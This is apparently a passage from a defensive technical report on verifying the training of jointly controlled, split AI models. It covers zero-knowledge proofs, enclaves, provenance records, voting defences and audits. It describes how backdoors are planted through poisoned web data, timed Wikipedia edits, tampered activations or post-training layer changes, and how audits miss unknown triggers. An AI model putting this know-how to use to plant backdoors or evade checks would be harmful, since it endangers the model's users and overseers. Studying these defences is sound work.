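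### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The trainer writes each training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them and match its commitments. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how the data can stay private while its commitment is public. Unlike random replay, such a proof covers every step, so training on even one unlisted example would make it fail.

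The drawback is that these proofs are slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one training step, covering 16 examples, of an image network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. Kaizen combines the proofs of successive steps into a single proof that occupies 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted.

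Later systems handle larger models by proving less of the training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept a language model's main weights fixed and trained only a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute commitments, and verification took less than four seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the training step. In their own measurements, a step on a 13-billion-parameter model with a 2,048-token input took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics processor has.

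*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster proofs for a similar type of add-on, at 17 to 31 seconds per step, and ties the proofs to records of the data's origin. The time depends on the size of the add-on, and Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not report the size of the base model, so its figures are hard to compare with those for zkLoRA.

Another approach is to prove something about the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, regardless of how long it had trained. But the proof does not establish which data produced the weights. An auditor who didn't know a backdoor's trigger would probably choose texts on which the model behaves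 normally. Liang and colleagues adopted this approach because they consider proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware also signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the program it has loaded. The attestation doesn't cover the training data, so to prove which examples the run used, the partners would need a program that hashes each example as it reads it, refuses any that are not on the list, and signs a record of the run.

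Confidential computing is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured an overhead of 10% to 13% when training language models with about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200 processors. Almost all of the overhead came from encrypting traffic between processors. The study did not test the hardware's security. All eight processors were in one machine, so the study also did not measure the overhead of sending encrypted data over a network, which partners at different sites would have to do.

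Older processors offer less protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other processors, problems that the next generation addresses. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the protected mode reduced the throughput of two language models by 18% and 21%, though these figures are for running the models, not training them.

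The partners must also trust the chip makers and the security of the enclave. Su and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that AI programs in trusted hardware can still be attacked through the chip's internal workings or the host machine. Partners from rival countries may not agree on whose chips to trust.

| Method | Cost | Largest model shown | What the partners must trust | Would one unlisted example be exposed? |
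|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting tests and replay (Choi and colleagues) | 1.3% of training compute, plus replay | 1 billion parameters for the overfitting pattern; 124 million for the attacks | A verifier who sees all data and weights | Very unlikely |
| Replay with gradient comparison (Su and colleagues) | 14.3% | 4 billion | Most of an audit committee | Only if the committee replays that segment and the change exceeds the limits |
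| Proof of full training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 15 minutes per step of 16 examples | 10 million | The cryptography and its implementation | Yes |
| Proof of training an add-on (Liao and colleagues) | 2 to 4 minutes per one-example step, plus commitments | 13 billion, mostly fixed | The cryptography and its implementation | Yes |
| Trusted hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | 10% to 13% | About 43 billion | The chip makers, the enclave and the training program | Yes, if the program checks every example |

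### Adapting the proof to a split model

All these methods assume that one trainer holds the whole model. The following design for a split model is inferred from how those methods work and does not describe a tested system.

1. Alice and Bob agree on a list of labelled examples and publish the root of its hash tree.
2. They each commit to a random number and then reveal it. The two numbers together determine the order of the examples.
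3. At every step, Alice signs the activations she sends and Bob signs for their receipt. They do the same for the gradients that Bob returns.
4. At the end of each segment, each party commits to its own parameters and optimizer state.
5. When training is complete, a fresh random number selects the segments to replay.

The signatures help a verifier identify who departed from the protocol. In the toy model from the first section, Alice's parameter was 2 and her example was 3, so she should have sent 6. If she signed an 8, the verifier would recompute the 6 and know the fault was hers. She might claim her parameter had been 2.67, so the verifier must also check that each segment starts from the parameters committed at the end of the previous one. The final commitment must match the model the partners use.

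Replay could catch some attacks that inspecting the data would miss. In VILLAIN, the attacker can hold entirely genuine data and add its trigger only to the activations. A verifier who recomputed those activations from the listed examples would get versions without the trigger, and the mismatch could reveal the tampering. SENTINEL's verifiers judge whether a signal looks normal, without recomputing what it should have been.

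The records could become very large. A signed hash shows only whether two sets of numbers are identical, and rounding differences would make even an honest replay fail to match, so the parties would have to store the actual activations and gradients until the verifier had chosen its segments. With the batch size of the GPT-2 experiments and 2,048 activations per token, as in Llama 3.2 1B, storing both at two bytes per number would take about 4 gigabytes per step, or about 72 terabytes for all 18,000 steps.

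Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a verifier needs the parameters of both parts to replay a complete step, and the split exists to keep them apart. A checkpoint from late in training would give the verifier nearly the finished model. Two verifiers could each replay one part, using the signed messages as the other part's contribution, but they could rebuild the model if they colluded.

An enclave could replay the segments, report whether they passed, and erase both parts of the model, but the complete model would briefly exist inside it. If the partners trust an enclave that far, they could also train the whole model in one and program it to require everyone's consent, which would make the split unnecessary. Using the enclave only for audits would need a smaller amount of protected hardware and expose the model for less time.

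Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid this exposure. Alice would prove that her activations came from her committed parameters and a listed example, and Bob would prove that his gradients came from those activations and the correct label. Neither would reveal any parameters to a verifier. Both would still face the computational overhead measured for proofs about undivided models.

The overfitting test needs only the loss on chosen examples, which the parties can compute together without revealing their parameters. It might help Bob notice if Alice had replaced many of the listed examples, but it would not help him find a few extra ones. A dishonest party could also falsify its share of the computation unless someone checked that too.

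### Tampering by parties that hold no data

A perfect record of the training data would not rule out a backdoor, because a party can also insert one by corrupting the training computation. The 2023 study of server-side attacks found this difficult, but Yu and colleagues later did it from the server, and Ersoy and colleagues from a middle stage, without adding or changing any training examples.

In each of these attacks, the examples could match the agreed list exactly, so the partners would need to verify what each party did with the examples as well as which ones it used. Replaying segments of the training run could reveal false gradients or unexplained parameter changes in those segments, and a zero-knowledge proof or a secure enclave could cover every step.

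Even that protection ends when training does. In the Dullahan attack of Pu and colleagues, the server trained honestly and altered its layers afterwards. The partners would therefore need to confirm, each time they ran the model, that every party was still using the parameters it had committed to. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm this, but Xia and colleagues report that proving one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model takes almost 15 minutes. Trusted hardware is more practical, adding about 1% to 3% overhead in the well-configured systems that Asad and Grunseid tested.

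Verifying the computation does not make the listed examples safe, either. The poisoned dog photograph in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment had a correct label and looked ordinary. If the partners approved such a photograph, an honest run would include it and every proof described here would pass. To protect against such examples, the partners have to record who supplied them and set limits on each supplier.

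## Recording where examples come from and limiting each source

Before training begins, the partners must decide which examples to put on their list. Recording who supplied each example lets them limit any one supplier's influence on the model.

### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record shows where an example came from, who supplied it and what anyone did to it afterwards. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes cryptographically protected provenance records as an alternative to algorithms that search the data for signs of an attack. For shared governance, a record would need at least five fields.

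| Field | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The organisation, account or device that contributed the example | Losing track of which examples share a source, so that nobody can remove them together |
| Time | When the supplier collected the example and when the partners received it | Slipping in an example after the partners have approved the list |
| Fingerprint | A hash of the exact content | Swapping the content after approval |
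| Signature | A code that only the holder of the supplier's secret key can produce and anyone can check | Submitting data in another party's name, or later denying having supplied it |
| Processing steps | Every crop, translation, filter or label, with the signature of whoever applied it | Hiding an alteration behind an honest origin |

Suppose Alice contributes a photograph and signs its fingerprint, and Bob crops it before training. Cropping changes the fingerprint, so Bob has to add an entry with the new fingerprint, a description of the crop and his signature. If the cropped version has a yellow square in the corner that the original lacks, the partners know Bob added it. Without signatures, he could have written the entry in Alice's name.

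### Web data that changed after collection

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would cost too much or raise problems of privacy or copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that some of the domain names will have expired by then. Anyone can buy an expired domain and put different pictures at the old addresses, so that the developer trains on pictures the list's compiler never saw.

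Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could carry out this attack on 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, for $60. That share is roughly 40,000 images. They then replaced 1,000 images in a private copy and trained a model on it. The model gave a particular image the attacker's chosen label 60% of the time, although the attacker could not change any captions. Carlini and colleagues also checked two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

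A fingerprint solves this problem if the compiler publishes one for each picture and developers discard any download that doesn't match. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, so this check also rejects harmless copies. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A more tolerant fingerprint, which ignores small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker could design poisoned pictures to match it. Governance partners can avoid the loss by storing the approved files themselves, if the law allows it.

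Fingerprints are less useful for sources that change constantly, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, and an attacker can predict roughly when the snapshot program will reach each article. An attacker who edited articles just beforehand could have got malicious text into an estimated 6.5% of English articles, ignoring defences such as limits on how fast one user can edit. The snapshot's fingerprint would match the poisoned text, so checking it would not reveal the attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimate that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

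### What official guidance recommends

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on protecting training data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) directs the guidance at defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Much of it would also suit jointly controlled models, though it does not deal with them.

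NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a signed provenance database in which users can add entries but can't change existing ones without detection. Whoever revises an example should sign the revision, and a permanently altered copy, such as a cropped picture, should get its own entry. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. The guidance also adopts the defences of Carlini and colleagues and advises buyers to ask dataset suppliers to formally state that their data contains no known compromised material.

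Some of the advice is weaker against backdoors. The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share. The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to indicate an attack than a gradual one, but a well-made backdoor causes no change in performance until someone uses the trigger.

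### Dropping sources that harm the model

Provenance records can also help to find poisoned data before the model goes into use. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, grouped examples by source, on the assumption that an attacker controls some sources but not all of them. Their method needs a set of test examples that the developer already trusts. It works as follows:

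1. Divide the untrusted examples into groups that share a source, such as a device or an account.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another on all but one.
3. Test both models on the trusted examples.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, discard the group permanently.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining group.

Judging examples as a group rather than one at a time makes the effect of poisoned data easier to see and requires far fewer training runs.

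Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier than a neural network. In one test, ten honest devices and two malicious ones contributed 1,000 artificial data points, 200 of them poisoned. The filter began to help once it had 120 trusted examples. With 280, more than a quarter of the number of points it was checking, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on honest data.

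The results also depended on how many devices the attacker controlled and how much data each device supplied. The table gives the accuracy of the finished model.

| Examples per device | Share of devices compromised | No filter | With the filter | Trained on honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68% | 80% | 87% |
| 10 | 20% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 50 | 10% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| 50 | 20% | 62% | 73% | 93% |
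| 50 | 40% | 50% | 74% | 93% |

With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, the filter did more harm than good. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that wrongly discarding a group of examples does more harm when the group is large. This is a concern for a governance consortium, because each member would contribute a very large group.

The method is also designed to stop an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. Suppose a partner contributes a million honest examples and 250 that create a backdoor. The model trained on everything might answer 950 of 1,000 trusted questions correctly, while the model trained without this partner might answer 940 because it had less data, so the filter would keep the partner. To catch the backdoor, the trusted examples would have to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

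Collusion could also defeat the filter. If two partners supplied the same poison, removing one partner's examples would leave the other's in place, and the model might not improve. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed independent sources and left collusion for future work.

One proposal for partners with no trusted data is to split each source's examples between training and testing, then judge each source using only test examples from the others. In a small simulation, removing the poisoned source from training appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78% when its false examples stayed in the test. When the test excluded them, accuracy rose to 93%. This version was not evaluated more fully.

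### A guaranteed limit on a few examples

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned examples without identifying them, whereas filtering depends on recognising a bad source. The method divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and combines the classifiers' answers by vote. It assigns each example to a part by its hash, so adding or removing an example changes only one part and at most one vote.

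If n_c classifiers vote for the winning class c, the answer is certain to survive any combination of insertions and deletions up to

ρ = ⌊ (n_c − max_{c′≠c} (n_{c′} + 1[c′ < c])) / 2 ⌋

Here c′ is any other class, 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ comes before c in the numbering and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The extra 1 accounts for ties, which the lower-numbered class wins.

Suppose 100 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a road sign, with 70 votes for "stop" and 30 for "speed limit". An attacker who inserts 20 examples can change at most 20 votes, which would make the result 50 to 50. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so the answer withstands 20 insertions if that class is "stop" and 19 if it is "speed limit". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

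The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker designs the examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool a cleanly trained model. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples before training, so an attacker gains nothing by presenting them in a harmful order.

Accuracy falls because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column below shows how many insertions or deletions at least half of the test images could withstand and still be classified correctly.

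| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed limit for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |

Increasing the number of classifiers, k, raises the highest possible limit, k/2, but makes each classifier worse. On CIFAR-10 the second effect was larger, and with 1,000 classifiers half of the images had no guarantee.

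A version for false labels performed much better. If the partners trust the images and doubt only the labels, every classifier can learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers then reached 89.0% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test images could withstand 392 false labels. This would suit partners who have inspected the inputs together but rely on one party for the labels.

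Language models are much harder to protect this way. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model into 500 parts would leave 520 million tokens for each. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters rather than 13 billion. The method also assumes a fixed list of classes, whereas a language model composes its answers.

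A better voting scheme might narrow this gap but probably wouldn't close it. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each example in several classifiers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its unproven conjecture is true, no defence can beat these voting methods by more than a constant factor, provided they train each classifier in the most data-efficient way.

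### One model for each data owner

A limit on the number of examples does little against a partner who contributes millions of them. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) instead limits the number of malicious owners. Each data owner trains a model on its own data and splits it into secret shares for a group of servers. The servers use secure multiparty computation to discard any model that scores poorly on a pooled set of test examples. The remaining models vote on each prediction, so an owner gets one vote no matter how many examples it poisoned.

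If the winning answer has c₁ votes and the runner-up has c₂, the answer survives t malicious owners, where

t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1

and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. A vote of 14 to 6 among 20 owners therefore withstands three malicious owners.

Chaudhari and colleagues showed that multiparty computation offers no protection by itself. When 20 owners trained a single model together in the usual way, one malicious owner could plant a backdoor that worked every time. SafeNet greatly reduced the success of backdoors, and for one neural network it cut training time by a factor of 39, because the owners did most of the work without encryption. Accuracy fell only slightly in the CIFAR-10 test, where ten owners each adapted the last layer of a ready-made network. Their networks' combined vote was 62.8% accurate, compared with 65% for one network adapted on the combined data and 54.0% for a typical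 owner's network.

These guarantees weaken quickly in small groups. With three owners, even a unanimous vote withstands only one malicious owner, and with two owners it withstands none. If one of three owners is malicious and the two honest models are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, both are right only 81% of the time. The attacker can decide the answer whenever the two honest models disagree. The accuracy filter may also exclude an honest owner whose data is unlike everyone else's.

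### Tracing a bad prediction to its source

Some poisoned examples will get past any filter, so partners also need a way to investigate successful attacks. *Poison Forensics* (2021) describes a method that starts with an input on which an attack worked and looks for the training examples responsible. Partners can then use provenance records to identify who supplied those examples.

The investigation is harder if the data is private, because a guilty party could hand over a clean dataset instead of the one it used. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system designed to prevent this. When training ends, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to its training data. After each prediction, Arc extends the receipt to cover the input and the answer. If someone later questions a prediction, the parties enter their data and model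 into a secure multiparty computation, which checks them against the receipt and then runs the agreed analysis. The analysis might search for poisoned examples or measure each party's contribution, and the parties learn only its result.

Lycklama and colleagues found that Arc's method of checking the data was up to 10,000 times faster than two alternatives. Arc also identifies any party that breaks off an audit, so a guilty partner can't sabotage it without being identified. Unlike a vote, the audit does not always need an honest majority, because some of the protocols Arc can use remain secure with a single honest computing party, although they are usually slower. This makes Arc a better fit for two or three partners than the voting methods.

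However, an audit needs a suspicious prediction to start from. Until someone triggers the backdoor, there is no such prediction to trace, and when the attacker does trigger it, the other partners may not notice that the prediction was wrong.

### What splitting the model adds to the cost

None of these experiments used a model whose layers belonged to different parties. The comparison below is inferred from how each method works.

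| Method | Joint training | Joint work for each prediction | Main difficulty in a split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by source (Baracaldo and colleagues) | One full run, plus another for each source | Same as for one model | Every test run needs the accused party's cooperation |
| Voting by partition (Levine and Feizi) | k runs on small datasets, with about the same total number of examples | k forward passes | Each party holds part of every model |
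| One model per owner (Chaudhari and colleagues) | None, if owners train alone | One forward pass per owner | Each owner has a complete model of its own |
| Audit with receipts (Lycklama and colleagues) | The usual run, plus making the receipt | The usual pass, plus extending the receipt | The audit needs multiparty computation, which is slow for large models |

With five partners, filtering by source would require six complete training runs. That might be feasible for brief fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model.

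The guarantee from voting holds only if an attacker can't influence a model except through its training examples. If Alice holds the input part of all 100 classifiers, she can tamper with each one and change all 100 votes without inserting any examples. Voting by partition would therefore protect the partners against outside suppliers, but it would protect them against each other only if they also verified every party's computation.

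SafeNet avoids this by letting each owner train a model alone, but the owner can then use that model without anyone else's consent. The partners would share control of only the vote. That might be acceptable if the combined model were much better than any single one.

Chaudhari and colleagues suggest a variant that needs less computation, in which all the models share pretrained layers and differ only in the last few. Alice could hold the shared layers and Bob the small final parts, so she would send him only one set of activations per prediction. But the shared layers must be free of tampering, and Alice might find Bob's few layers easy to replace, as attackers often did in Li and colleagues' experiments.

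### An admission rule for governing parties

The partners could combine these ideas in a rule for admitting data. The following is a proposal, not a description of a tested system.

1. Every partner must approve a source before any of its examples enter training. Websites, accounts or subsidiaries under the same control count as one source.
2. Each source has a fixed quota, as a number of examples, for material that the other partners have not inspected.
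3. New examples wait in quarantine for a set period before the partners commit to the final list.
4. If an agreed standard of evidence implicates a source, any partner can demand its removal and the retraining of the model without it.

The quota applies only to uninspected examples because a useful contribution to a language model may contain millions of documents. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to make a pretrained model produce gibberish, so five partners might each be allowed 20, which would keep their total to 100 even if they all colluded. Even 20 could be too many in fine-tuning, where other experiments created backdoors with 15 to 23 examples. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, so the partners could reasonably insist on reading every example.

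Nobody can read the billions of documents used in pretraining. The partners could take most of them from public sources and each download a copy independently. Comparing the copies' fingerprints would reveal a document that one partner had altered, but not one that an outsider had poisoned before anyone downloaded it. A low limit on documents from each website would help against poisoning by outsiders, unless the attacker owned many websites. Carlini and colleagues also mention accepting a captioned image only if it appears on many different sites.

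Quarantining new data gives the partners time to inspect samples and remove duplicates, and gives outsiders time to correct vandalised pages. The partners could also train a small trial model on the data, though testing it would probably not reveal a backdoor.

How much training the partners must repeat to remove a source depends on when its examples entered the run. If the examples first appeared nine-tenths of the way through, the partners could return to the checkpoint before that point and repeat the last tenth. If the examples were spread throughout, the partners would have to start again. Adding doubtful sources late therefore reduces the retraining needed to remove them, but it leaves less clean training afterwards to weaken a backdoor.

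Splitting the model makes the right of removal hard to enforce. Retraining requires every partner, so the one that supplied the poison could block it by refusing to take part. The others could refuse to run the poisoned model, but then nobody would have a model. One solution would be for each partner to deposit encrypted checkpoints of its part with an outside body, which would release them to a replacement partner if an agreed panel ruled against the original one. But the outside body and the panel could then override a veto together, and the model was split to prevent anyone from doing that.

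### Harmful examples with perfect records

A signature identifies the supplier of an example but does not establish that the example is safe. The NSA guidance similarly states that content credentials, which are signed records attached to media files, are not enough on their own to determine whether the content is true. A partner that expects to gain more from a backdoor than it would lose if caught can sign every poisoned document under its own name.

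Reading the examples may not help either. A recent finding known as subliminal learning suggests that text can carry a hidden trait without any planted trigger. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers alone, it sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

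Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose weights are public. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, models that the partners train in full may be less vulnerable. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

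The processing field should therefore name any model that generated an example and the instructions it received. The governance partners would then treat a list of numbers from one partner's own model as a doubtful source, even if the numbers looked harmless. They would still have to trust the supplier to fill in the field honestly, unless they generated the examples together.

### The conflict between inspection and privacy

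A hospital that joins a consortium to keep its records on site can't also let the other members read every record. The partners have to choose between keeping the data confidential and being able to check it.

Some tools reduce the conflict. Arc keeps the data private during an audit, although its designers warn that the result can itself reveal something about the data. In an earlier system, Holmes, a party proves before training that its dataset has certain statistical properties, such as a particular mix of cases, without revealing the records. Such a test could expose a badly skewed dataset, but a few hundred poisoned records among millions would hardly affect the statistics. The partners could also appoint a reviewer to read the records under a duty of confidentiality, but they would have to trust the reviewer's honesty and skill.

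Inspection can weaken shared control even when the data is not confidential. If Alice gives Bob every example so he can check for poison, she also gives him the data he would need to train a replacement for her part of the model.
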